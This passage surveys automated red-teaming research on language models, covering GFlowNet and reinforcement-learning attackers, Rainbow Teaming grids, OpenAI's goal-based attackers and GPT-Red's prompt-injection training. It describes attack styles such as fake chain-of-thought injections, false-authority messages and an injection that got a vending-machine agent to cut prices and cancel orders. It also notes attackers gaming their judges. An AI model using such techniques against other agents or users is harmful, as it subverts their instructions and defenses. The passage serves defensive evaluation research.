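Kwon and colleagues had each attacker write 1,024 attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and grouped the successful ones by meaning. The table includes Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that its developers had trained on other models. The numbers are averages over three trials.

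| Attacker | Successful attacks | Distinct groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 939 | 3 |
| PPO with curiosity | 376 | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 960 | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 948 | 134 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 75 |
| Few-shot prompting | 26 | 21 |

PPO matches attacker A from the first section almost exactly, with a success rate of 92% and three kinds of attack. Rewarding curiosity hardly helped in this test, and the ordinary GFlowNet also narrowed its range of attacks. Stable-GFlowNet performed clearly best for a budget of 1,024 attempts.

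Stable-GFlowNet isn't necessarily the most varied attacker, though. Its successes averaged seven to a group, while nearly every success from Jailbreak-R1 was in a group of its own. With about 13 times as many attempts, Jailbreak-R1 would have had as many successes as Stable-GFlowNet, and possibly more groups. When Kwon and colleagues tried the attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, Stable-GFlowNet's successes fell into 90 groups and few-shot prompting's into 78, although few-shot prompting had less than a fifth as many successes. A tester who can tolerate many failed attempts may not need a trained attacker to find variety.

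Much of the gain came from the new fluency test. With the original loss, replacing p₀ with this test raised the number of groups from 14 to 67. Removing Z raised it to 108, and ignoring noisy pairs raised it to 121. Because p₀ gives the GFlowNet the same optimum as a KL-penalised attacker, the largest improvement came from changing the target distribution rather than from training better towards the old one.

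### Repairing the target during the search

Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet attackers concentrate on the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit. Three example prompts from one attacker were rewordings of the same question about how to find out where somebody lives. An attacker can earn high rewards this way as long as the weakness exists, so Yun and colleagues remove it.

In Active Attacks, the attacker trains for a while as before. The researchers then train the target to refuse all the successful attacks collected so far, reset the attacker to its original weights and empty its replay buffer. The old attacks now get little reward, so the new attacker has to find different ones. After five rounds, the variety of attacks stops increasing, and a final attacker learns from the attacks of every round. Training the target to refuse attacks added 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours of training.

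Microsoft's experiments suggested that a changing defender only delays narrowing. Resetting the attacker may do more, because it restores the variety that training removed. The permanent collection also keeps the attacks from each round, so the final attacker can produce a broad range of attacks even if each temporary attacker was narrow.

Yun and colleagues trained four small models to refuse attacks from each method, then tested them on attacks from all the methods. The models resisted 83% of these on average after training on a curious attacker's output, 91% after ordinary GFlowNet attacks and 99.7% after Active Attacks. Attacks collected on a model with 1.5 billion parameters also helped much larger models. After training on those from Active Attacks, Llama 3.3 70B resisted 99% of the test attacks, compared with 71% after training on ordinary GFlowNet attacks.

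The paper's headline result is a more than 400-fold improvement in cross-attack success, from 0.07% to 31.28%. GFlowNet attacks succeed 0.07% of the time against a target trained on Active Attacks, while Active Attacks succeeds 31.28% of the time against a target trained on GFlowNet attacks. Because both the attacker and the target differ, the ratio of these rates doesn't measure a gain in any attacker's success rate. The ratio is also unstable, because 0.07% of 1,024 attacks is less than one attack. The gap between the two rates is still strong evidence that Active Attacks covers most of what the GFlowNet finds and a good deal more.

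The near-perfect resistance is less conclusive because the test attacks came from the same group of methods, including Active Attacks itself. A model can also reach 100% resistance by refusing too much. Scores on six benchmarks of general ability stayed about the same, but these contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Yun and colleagues also propose measuring variety by category of harm. Llama Guard 2 assigns each attack to a category, and two attacks count as different only if their categories differ. By this measure, attacks from curious attackers and ordinary GFlowNets were much less varied than their embedding distances suggested. But the measure can still be high when a single trick works in every category, as can coverage of a fixed list of threats.

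### A diversity term on familiar and new goals

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), NVIDIA researchers tested a simpler bonus on an attacker that receives its goal in plain words. Among the attackers trained without the bonus, the best one's success rate rose from 34% before training to 85% after it on goals it had trained on, and from 21% to 29% on new goals. Its successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model.

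The researchers then added a bonus for attacks that differed from a reference set the untrained model had written in advance. In one setting, the bonus slightly lowered success on familiar goals but raised it on new ones, and the successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. The bonus may have kept the attacker from specialising too much in its training goals. In another setting, which had given the best results without the bonus, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals.

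The researchers couldn't explain the collapse. They had given success and diversity equal weight and didn't have the compute to try other weightings. Hong and colleagues had already warned that novelty can overwhelm the main goal if its weight is wrong. The fixed reference set is another possible weakness. It doesn't include the attacker's recent output, so an attacker can earn the bonus by moving away from the untrained model's attacks and then repeating a single new one. Even in the successful setting, the gain may have been partly superficial, because the researchers read samples of the attacks and couldn't identify any new features in those from the attacker trained with the bonus.

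## Choosing the variety in advance: Rainbow Teaming and OpenAI's generated goals

A novelty bonus rewards an attacker for being different but doesn't specify which differences matter, and attackers have earned it by adding irrelevant sentences and exploiting errors in the judge. Two methods from 2024 define the variety they want before the search begins. For Rainbow Teaming, researchers at Meta, University College London and Oxford drew up a grid of topics and tricks and looked for one good attack for each combination. OpenAI had a language model write thousands of goals, then trained an attacker to pursue whichever goal it received. With either method, a tester can count the cells or goals that still lack a successful attack, but this measures coverage only of the list that a person or model wrote.

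### One cycle of Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, adapted MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a grid of solutions and stores only the best one found for each cell. Their grid has ten categories of risk, such as fraud, self-harm and terrorism, and ten styles of attack, such as role play, slang and false authority. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. A cycle of the search has five steps:

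1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random, as the parent, and a different cell as the destination. It strongly favours destinations where the current prompt is weak.
2. A language model called the mutator rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
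4. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt received.
5. If the new answer is more harmful, or the cell was empty, the new prompt takes the cell.

Llama 2 70B served as both mutator and judge, without extra training. The judge compares answers instead of scoring them because scores have a maximum. When the researchers used a score from Llama Guard, the cells soon reached that maximum and the search almost stopped replacing prompts. Attack success rose when measured by Llama Guard but fell when measured by GPT-4, so the search had probably begun to exploit Llama Guard's mistakes.

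### A small grid by hand

Take two risks and two styles, and let a number from 0 to 1 show how harmful the target's answer is.

| | Role play | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Hacking | 0.3 | empty |

Suppose the program picks the role-play prompt about fraud as the parent. It then picks the destination from the other cells, each with a probability proportional to e^(−score/0.1), where 0.1 is the temperature Samvelyan and colleagues used. If an empty cell counts as 0, it has about a 70% chance, the cell that scored 0.1 has 26%, and the cell that scored 0.3 has less than 4%.

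In the first cycle, the mutator changes the topic from fraud to hacking and the style from role play to misspellings. The target's answer scores only 0.2 for harmfulness, but the program stores the prompt because its cell was empty. In the second cycle, the mutator changes this weak prompt's topic to fraud and keeps the misspellings. The result scores 0.7 and replaces the cell's previous prompt, which scored 0.1. In the third cycle, the mutator turns the 0.7 prompt into a role play about hacking, which scores 0.25. The program discards it because the cell already holds a prompt that scored 0.3.

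| | Role play | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Hacking | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Training for reward alone would favour the 0.7 prompt. In the grid, it competes only with other misspelled prompts about fraud, so it can't replace weaker prompts in other cells. The search keeps weak prompts because they can lead to strong ones, as in the second cycle, where one led to the strongest. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this with two simpler versions, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Both succeeded less often than the full method.

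Researchers commonly score such grids in two ways. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a prompt, which rose here from 75% to 100%. The QD-Score ("quality-diversity") is the sum of the numbers in the grid, which rose from 1.0 to 1.8. If an attack must score at least 0.5 to count as a success, half of the prompts in the finished grid fail, even though coverage is 100%.

### What a nearly full grid contains

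After 2,000 cycles, each with a batch of at least 16 prompts, about 92% of the prompts in the grid got unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, according to GPT-4. For Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B the figure was 98%. On a sample of 100 prompts and answers, GPT-4 classed 66% of the answers as unsafe and four of the researchers classed 70% that way on average, so GPT-4 doesn't seem to have inflated the rates.

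A more serious problem is that the 100 cells may not contain 100 different attacks. The program labels each prompt with the cell it was meant for and never checks that it fits. The categories also overlap, so one prompt can suit several cells. When the researchers switched off the similarity filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused its best prompts across cells. Even with the filter on, each prompt is compared only with its parent, so two prompts with the same parent can still be almost identical.

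Within a cell, the search is also free to find the easiest request in its category, so a success in the fraud row shows that the target will assist with some fraud but is little evidence that it will assist with any particular one. When Samvelyan and colleagues gave Rainbow Teaming 100 specific harmful requests from the public test JailbreakBench, with ten prompts for each, the benchmark's own classifier counted successes on only seven requests and Llama Guard on 41. PAIR with the same mutator did worse, succeeding on one and eleven respectively. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 18% of HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 70B, 16% against GPT-4o and none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

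Samvelyan and colleagues also applied the method to factual errors, with a grid of topics, question words and question lengths. The search reached 97% coverage, compared with 90% when the mutator wrote every question from scratch. Questions that exposed an error scored 1, but a question that the target answered correctly could still fill an empty cell, with a score of 0.1, and serve as a parent later. The average score of 0.91 implies that about 90% of the cells held a question that exposed an error. An error counted only if a larger model from the same family gave a better answer, so the search couldn't find mistakes that the two models share.

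A third grid, for cyberattacks, used ten tactics and ten bands of prompt length. A classifier counted all the prompts as successful, while human experts counted 80% to 94%, depending on the target model. These axes make coverage easy to inflate, because ten versions of one request that differ only in length can fill a row.

### Training on the results

To test whether the attacks could help make a model more resistant, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B, producing 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs and tested it on the 300 from the other three. The attacks' success rate on those 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. The model's scores on two general tests fell by less than a point.

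They then ran the search again on the repaired model, and it filled 39% of the grid with successful attacks. The repair had looked almost complete on the 300 test prompts because the search had tailored those prompts to the old model. The new search used the same categories, styles and mutator, so these remaining failures were all in areas the developers had already listed and trained on.

The training did carry over to a different kind of search, cutting PAIR's success on the JailbreakBench requests from 14% to zero. Prompts from the grid also transferred to other models about half the time on average, with four tries each. Prompts made for Llama 3 8B worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time, but prompts made for Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. The same asymmetry between hard and easy targets appeared with GCG.

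### Adding memory

Rainbow Teaming keeps no record of a prompt once a better one replaces it. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) stored the last three winning prompts for each cell, with a model's comments on how well each had worked, and showed these to the mutator. It used 11 risk categories and the same ten styles. Against Llama 2 7B, prompts from the finished grid succeeded 74% of the time with memory and 54% without it. After 1,000 cycles, the success rate was 65% with three stored prompts but 49% with four.

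The 54% is much lower than the 92% in the original paper. Toh and colleagues attribute this mainly to their mutator, which had 7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, although their categories and judge also differed. An empty or unsuccessful cell can therefore mean either that the target resists such attacks or that the mutator is bad at writing them.

In their results by category, none of the ten prompts seeking specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, succeeded without memory, but seven did with it. For privacy, the number rose from three to nine. Neither version succeeded in the child sexual exploitation category. The target may be robust there, but the lack of successes is weak evidence of safety, since the version without memory also had none for specialised advice.

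### Training attackers for particular cells

A grid can also shape the training of an attacker model. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained four small attackers with GFlowNets and divided the attack styles among them. Every 400 steps, the method reassigned the styles based on which ones each attacker wrote most often. The grid had 154 cells, from 14 risk categories and 11 styles (the ten from Rainbow Teaming plus the plain request).

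During training, an attacker receives a cell and writes a prompt for it. The reward is

probability of the right risk category × probability of the right style × harmfulness of the answer,

with all three estimated by judge models. If an answer scores 0.9 for harmfulness and 0.8 for category, but the prompt scores only 0.1 for style, the reward is 0.07. A less harmful attack with 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 earns 0.43. Unlike Rainbow Teaming, this method checks whether a prompt belongs in its cell. Old attacks go into a separate store for each cell, so successes in an easy cell can't crowd out those in a hard one.

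The table gives the QD-Score, with coverage in brackets. The plain reinforcement-learning and GFlowNet attackers didn't receive cells.

| Source of prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing lists of harmful requests | 6.6 (11%) | 2.2 (12%) | 3.1 (13%) |
| Reinforcement learning for harm | 64.4 (58%) | 68.9 (60%) | 80.3 (66%) |
| GFlowNet | 89.0 (81%) | 73.4 (75%) | 97.3 (79%) |
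| Four attackers trained by cell | 101.3 (97%) | 95.2 (99%) | 129.6 (97%) |

The first row shows that the existing lists contained no examples of seven of the 11 styles. A grid makes this gap visible, but a tester could easily overlook it in a long file of prompts.

On Llama and Gemma, the gain in the last row came entirely from filling more cells. Dividing each QD-Score by the number of occupied cells gives the average harmfulness of the prompts in them, which was 0.71 for the GFlowNet and 0.68 for the four attackers on Llama, 0.64 and 0.62 on Gemma, and 0.80 and 0.87 on Qwen. The final scores also use the same kinds of judgement that served as the reward, so the four attackers were trained for this test and the others weren't. The experiment shows that attackers can learn to fill a grid, which is a narrower result than finding more of a target's weaknesses.

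### Goals that come with their own tests

Rainbow Teaming requires someone to define the rows and columns of a grid. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI object that this takes too much work, and they left most of it to a language model. In one version, they gave GPT-4 Turbo a few examples and asked it for 200 more goals at a time. In another, a model turned existing harmful requests into goals.

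Each goal has an instruction and a test. For example, the instruction might be to persuade the user to exercise daily, and the test question would be whether the target's reply urges daily exercise. A language model answers the question, and the probability it gives to "yes" measures the attack's success. Having a test for each goal makes it possible to train an attacker for prompt injection, where no general judge can work because the same reply, such as one in the style of a pirate, may be what one user wanted and a sign of a successful injection for another.

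The attacker makes several attempts at each goal. After each one, it learns whether the attempt worked and whether it was too similar to earlier ones, and then it has to write something new. The reward for an attempt is

R = success × closeness to an example × difference in style × brevity.

The example is a simple attack written for that goal. The attacker is rewarded for staying close to it only on the first attempt. This keeps it from opening with the same attack for every goal, because each goal has a different example. From the second attempt onwards, the attacker is rewarded for differing in style from its earlier attempts. It is also rewarded for brevity, because it could otherwise make an attack look different by adding arbitrary text.

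Because the parts are multiplied, a low score on any one of them keeps the total low. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference earns 0.09, while one that scores 0.5 for both earns 0.25. If the parts were added, both attacks would earn 1.0.

### Why style is separated from topic

Ordinary embeddings can make an attack on a new topic look like a new technique. They also make attempts at the same goal look similar, even if the techniques vary, because the attempts share a topic.

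Beutel and colleagues therefore take the embeddings of the example attacks for all the goals in a training batch and find the directions they span. They subtract the part of each generated attack's embedding that lies in those directions and treat the rest as the attack's style. The difference reward is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the attack's style and that of any earlier attempt in the series. They then rescale this reward across the batch.

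For example, let the first of three numbers represent topic and the other two represent style. The first attempt is (3, 1, 0). A second attempt could keep the topic and change the style, giving (3, 0, 1), or keep the style and drift off topic, giving (1, 1, 0). With the full embeddings, the attacker earns 1 − 9/10 = 0.10 for the new style and 0.11 for the drift, so it gains nothing by changing style. With the first number removed, it earns 1 for the new style and 0 for the drift.

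In practice the separation can't be complete, because an example attack has a style as well as a topic, and subtracting the directions it occupies removes some of the style too.

### Results on prompt injection and jailbreaks

The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. For prompt injection, Beutel and colleagues trained the attackers on 4,664 goals with the attack hidden in web pages, then tested them on 1,102 new goals with the attack hidden in the output of software tools. For jailbreaks, they used 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals, and used OpenAI's general moderation classifier to judge whether an attack had succeeded. Each figure for a trained attacker in the table is an average over three training runs and ten attempts per goal. Higher style diversity means that the attacks differ more.

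| Attacker | Injection success | Injection style diversity | Jailbreak success | Jailbreak style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, not trained | 2% | 0.78 | 1% | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for harm only | not tested | not tested | 96% | 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonus | not tested | not tested | 69% | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, trained on single attempts | 32% | 0.56 | 89% | 0.31 |
| The same, trained on series of attempts | 42% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.38 |
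| The same, with style separated | 35% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.48 |

For jailbreaks, each addition made the attacks more varied in style but somewhat less successful. The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of the attacker trained only for harm, but its attacks were far more varied. For injection, the gain in style diversity from 0.56 to 0.62 is smaller than the variation between runs. The success rates for injection are more convincing, because the attackers were given new goals in a kind of material they hadn't trained on.

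Beutel and colleagues report a serious flaw in their jailbreak results. When they scored the attacks by each goal's own test, the attacker trained on single attempts succeeded 15% of the time, and those trained on series of attempts only 3%. The attackers had mostly learned to get content that the moderation classifier would flag, whether or not it matched the goal.

The reward made this likely. For jailbreaks, success was the average of the goal's own test and the moderation score. An attack that ignores the goal but always triggers the moderation classifier scores 0.5, while one that satisfies both measures 40% of the time, and otherwise neither, averages 0.4. Multiplying the two measures, as the researchers did with the other parts of the reward, would have given the first attack a score of zero, but it might also have left an attacker model early in training with too little reward to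 learn from.

In a further test with one run per version, closeness to the examples added much more variety to the jailbreaks than the goals' own tests, which added little. The long list of goals seems to have helped mainly by supplying varied texts to imitate. Counting the 654 goals as covered because 79% of the attacks succeeded would therefore greatly overstate coverage. For injection, though, an attack counted as a success only if it passed the goal's own test.

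### What the lists leave out

The two grids for Llama 2 7B show that a nearly full grid can miss a whole area of failure. Rainbow Teaming filled more than 90% of its grid with successful attacks, but its ten categories don't include privacy or intellectual property. When Toh and colleagues included rows for these categories and tested the same model, they found successful attacks in nine and eight of the ten cells, respectively. Rainbow Teaming's grid would also have had no row for the failure of DeepMind's chatbot, which gave out a real person's phone number.

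The columns have gaps too. All ten styles are ways of writing one readable message, so there is no column for GCG's suffixes or for attacks that build up over several messages. There is also no column for requests for the answer as code or a translation, which made up about half of the early successes in Tava's experiments. Ruby Teaming and Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming use the same ten styles, so comparing the three methods can't reveal a trick that the original list omitted.

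Some columns may also be redundant. Slang, misspellings and uncommon dialects all change how a request is written, and a model that recognises harmful requests only in standard English could fail on all three for the same reason. In a grid with ten risk categories, that weakness would fill 30 cells.

Human choices still limit coverage when a model writes the goals. OpenAI's researchers chose the kinds of injection goal, which included adding a link, an image or a phrase, answering an unrelated question, and replying in an odd style. GPT-4 Turbo supplied thousands of variations. Each test checks only the target's reply, so an agent that quietly forwarded an email and then answered normally would pass. Feffer and colleagues describe coverage as a design decision, which applies here as much as it does to human testers.

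Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed and suggest future versions could discover new ones automatically. That would require recognising a failure that fits no existing category, but their judge compares answers using a written list of what makes an answer harmful.

### Do longer lists help?

A longer list of topics helps with gaps like the missing privacy row. It also makes it harder for a tester to cover a broad category with only its easiest request. Zhou and colleagues used a taxonomy of 314 risk categories. If ten broad categories replaced them, a tester could report full coverage after ten successes and leave 304 of the narrower categories untested.

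Their system, AutoRedTeamer, needs only the name of a category. One model breaks the category into scenarios and writes test prompts. Another chooses attacks from a library, guided by a record of which combinations have worked. Zhou and colleagues compared the system with AIR-Bench, a fixed set of human-curated prompts for the same 314 categories. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 21% of the AIR-Bench prompts and 90% of AutoRedTeamer's. The fixed prompts had made the model look much safer than it was against an attacker that adapts.

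When a prompt keeps failing, AutoRedTeamer replaces it with a new one modelled on prompts that have succeeded, so the 90% success rate doesn't mean that it broke 90% of the categories' scenarios. Replacing prompts raises the rate, but it removes scenarios that the target handles well and makes the set more like the prompts that already worked. The claim that the prompts are about as diverse as AIR-Bench's is also weakly supported, since it relies on a two-dimensional plot of successful prompts from three of 43 broader groups of categories.

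A longer list of topics doesn't add new kinds of attack, so AutoRedTeamer expands that list too. It started with four human-designed attacks. A second agent then added eight more by searching recent research papers, writing code for promising methods and combining ideas into new ones. The additions included attacks based on logic puzzles and obscure cultural references. On HarmBench requests, the success rate against Llama 3.1 70B was 75% with only the human-designed attacks, 78% with only the agent's and 82% with both.

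The agent's attacks are useful, but they come mostly from what researchers have already published. A new attack also has to succeed on at least 30% of a validation set to enter the library. That rule saves effort but excludes attacks that rarely work, and those may be the only ones that reach an unusual weakness. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities and biases of the models inside the system limit its variety.

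Longer lists also take more prompts to search. Rainbow Teaming generated at least 32,000 prompts for 100 cells, or 320 per cell. With 314 categories and ten styles, the same effort per cell would take about a million prompts. Testers with a fixed budget have to search each cell of a longer list less thoroughly, and a weak search can miss failures, as Toh and colleagues' row of zeros for specialised advice shows.

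In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) give an attacker model a description of a person, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and have it write a harmful request from that person's point of view. They don't start from a list of harmful requests because, they argue, methods that rewrite such a list produce prompts too similar to it. The mean embedding distance between the 820 most effective prompts was 0.83, compared with 0.29 to 0.67 for five methods that rewrite existing requests. The prompts succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-4o and 44% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

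Some of these successes may be false alarms. The prompts often look like ordinary professional questions. When Diao and colleagues asked eight models whether the prompts could lead to unsafe answers, six flagged fewer than 20% of them. Yet Llama Guard 2 classified 64% to 84% of those six models' answers as harmful. Either the models failed to flag well-hidden dangers or Llama Guard 2 misclassified some technical advice as harmful.

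The descriptions of people also form a list, but a much longer and less deliberate one, which a language model compiled from web text. More than half of the people behind the 820 prompts came from healthcare, construction and manufacturing. Diao and colleagues included a prompt in the 820 only if a trained model predicted that it would work on all six of their small target models, which would usually exclude weaknesses peculiar to one model.

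## Training against many defenders: OpenAI's GPT-Red, 2026

A grid or a list of goals sets the variety of attacks before the search begins. OpenAI has also tried to get variety from the attacker's opponents. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that trained against many of the company's models at once, mainly on prompt injection. It followed an earlier attacker that OpenAI trained to find injections against its browser agent, described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). GPT-Red did far better than the human attackers in a copy of the 2025 injection challenge, and OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues also say that the attacks are diverse, but they support this with examples and one transfer experiment and do not measure diversity.

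### One round of training

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest safety training run that any developer has documented. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training program draws a task, such as answering a question from search results, and a defender from the pool.
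2. It picks one place where the attacker may change the text, such as a web page or the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking private data. The user's instructions and trusted files are off limits.
3. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by exceeding a length limit. A rejected attack earns nothing.
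5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Both models are updated on the results.

Because the defender also has to finish the task, it can't win simply by stopping work whenever it sees something suspicious.

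In the third step, GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point. After a trial it gets feedback from judge models, sometimes the defender's whole response, and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens. The attacker can use these probabilities much as GCG uses its loss, to tell that a change helped even when the attack still failed. In a test with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that repeatedly trying and revising one attack worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when that number was large.

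In one published example, the defender had to report the first car brand in a message, and GPT-Red's goal was to make it report the second. GPT-Red wrote a program that tested five wordings of the same trick, five times each. Four worked every time and the fifth worked once, so it submitted one of the reliable four. This search was efficient, but GPT-Red's reward did not encourage it to look for a second trick. The reward depends on whether the final attack is valid and works, with no bonus for novelty. Any variety in the attacks therefore has to come from the tasks, the goals and the defenders.

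### Why one trick pays less against several defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training only the attacker made this more likely and produced attackers that did worse against unfamiliar defenders. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for either finding, but both fit Tava's results, in which an attacker narrowed quickly against a fixed defender and more slowly against a changing one.

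OpenAI's remedy was to use many defenders, including some that were very good at resisting particular kinds of attack. To see why this could help, suppose there are three defenders and three tricks, with these chances of success:

| Trick | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | 90% | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| Fake reasoning | 10% | 90% | 10% | 37% |
| Odd formatting | 10% | 10% | 90% | 37% |

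An attacker that faces only defender 1 does best by always claiming false authority, which works 90% of the time. If it faces all three defenders equally often, the same trick works only 37% of the time. An attacker that matches the trick to the defender still succeeds 90% of the time, but it has to keep using all three tricks.

The attacker also has to identify which defender it is facing. If it had to submit an attack without any trials, each trick would succeed 37% of the time on average, and so would any mixture of them. It would lose nothing by using only one trick, and training tends to settle on one of several equally good options, as Sinha and colleagues showed. With trials, the attacker can try one trick and, if that fails, switch to another.

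The remedy fails if one trick works on every defender. A fourth trick that succeeded 95% of the time against all three defenders would beat even perfect matching, and the attacker would have good reason to use only that trick. OpenAI's attackers had found something close to this, a "fake chain-of-thought" attack in which the inserted text imitates the defender's own reasoning, so the defender treats the attacker's instructions as conclusions it has already reached. Such attacks worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and Wallace and colleagues say they work reliably on a wide range of models.

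Training the defenders at the same time can remove that advantage. In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to new ones. Early in training it used simple commands to ignore previous instructions, and later it used fake reasoning. Later versions of the attacker also did better against nearly every version of the defender, old or new, so the attacker hadn't just adapted to its latest opponent. That doesn't prove it had kept its older strategies, because a single new strategy that beat every version would give the same result.

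Even when training against many defenders works, it gives the attacker only a limited incentive to vary its attacks. For a given task and goal, an attacker facing nine defenders needs at most nine tricks, and fewer if some defenders share a weakness.

### How varied are the attacks?

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work on the others, which the researchers take as a sign that the attacker had found diverse strategies suited to particular models.

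The result is good evidence that the attacker tailored its attacks, but it doesn't show how many strategies the attacker had. GCG's suffixes also often fail to transfer between models, although many of them seem to work through the same mechanism. Similarly, nine fake messages from an administrator, each worded to suit one defender, might fail on the other eight. Attacks can also fail by chance. An attack that works half the time against one defender will fail on half its repeats against that defender, so its failures against other defenders are a sign of tailoring only if they happen more than half the time.

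The other evidence comes from reading the attacks. Wallace and colleagues report "strong diversity" between attempts at the same task, and say that GPT-Red readily follows guidance about which strategy to use. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a diversity score, a count of strategies, or figures comparing attackers trained against one defender with those trained against many. OpenAI already had a suitable measure, the style diversity score that Beutel and colleagues used in 2024.

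The appendix includes eight randomly chosen examples of GPT-Red's attacks. At least three insert fake reasoning, and at least three others imitate output from software the agent is using, such as a notice that a required check is missing. A tester might count these as two attack families, or as one in which text is made to look as if it came from a source the agent trusts. The attacks' aims are more varied and include stealing data, diverting payments and installing malicious software, but they came from goals that OpenAI supplied, so their variety is little evidence of GPT-Red's own inventiveness. Eight examples are also far too few to estimate how varied GPT-Red's attacks are overall.

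One of OpenAI's stated aims was to train a single attacker that could produce varied attacks, so that developers wouldn't need many specialised attackers. Yet several of the paper's test sets for direct injection, in which the attack is in the user's own message, came from specialised attackers. One specialised in fake reasoning, another in fake conversations that override the system's instructions, and a third in short prompts with unusual formatting, symbols or languages. A fourth set came from an attacker trained against ten strong defenders. Much of the variety in these tests comes from pooling several attackers, whether OpenAI planned the specialisation or it emerged during training.

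Some of that variety also comes from grading mistakes. In one task, the defender had to avoid symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities. These attacks look new and count as successes, but they expose a fault in the test rather than in the defender.

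### GPT-Red and people on the same scenarios

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI built an internal copy of the 2025 injection challenge with GPT-5.1 as the target. The researchers removed the human attack from each scenario and had GPT-Red write a new one. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios or goals. According to OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

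These two figures may not measure the same thing. The 13% is probably an average over individual human attacks, not the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. Wallace and colleagues describe it as an average success rate, and in the original challenge participants broke 35% of the scenarios at least once even against the most resistant model. GPT-Red could test and revise each attack on GPT-5.1 before submitting it, and its failed trials didn't count against it.

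Part of the gap may reflect how many tries each side had. If one human attack has a 13% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 13 independent attacks works is 1 − 0.87¹³, or about 84%. In practice, people would need more than 13 attacks to reach that rate, because some scenarios are harder than others.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is fairer, because GPT-5.5 could use the same tool for trying out attacks. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without trials, it did about as well as people. It did much better with trials, but GPT-Red had a higher success rate for the same number of trials, so the training taught GPT-Red more than to keep trying. In another test, the two models tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new successes.

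GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order another expensive item and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. It added false details to make its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. Success against a real system is stronger evidence of practical danger than success in a training task, although the trick is familiar and people chose the goals.

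None of these results shows that GPT-Red has better coverage than people, because a single trick could succeed in many scenarios. Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. People were also able to find its best-known discovery, the fake chain-of-thought attack. Wallace and colleagues describe the attack as new when they found it, but they note that another research group found it independently. Dziemian and colleagues also identified fake reasoning among the strategies that people used.

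### What GPT-5.6 learned to resist

GPT-5.6 encountered GPT-Red's attacks during its own reinforcement learning. OpenAI then tested it in several ways, with very different results.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share resisted |
|---|---|
| Human attacks saved from the 2025 challenge | 100% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 99.95% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the challenge's scenarios | more than 96% |
| Direct injections with fake reasoning | 95.9% |
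| Held-out attacks and tasks for indirect injection | just over 50% to 89% |

The improvement was large, since GPT-5.1 had resisted only 5.2% of the direct injections with fake reasoning. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and didn't refuse legitimate requests more often.

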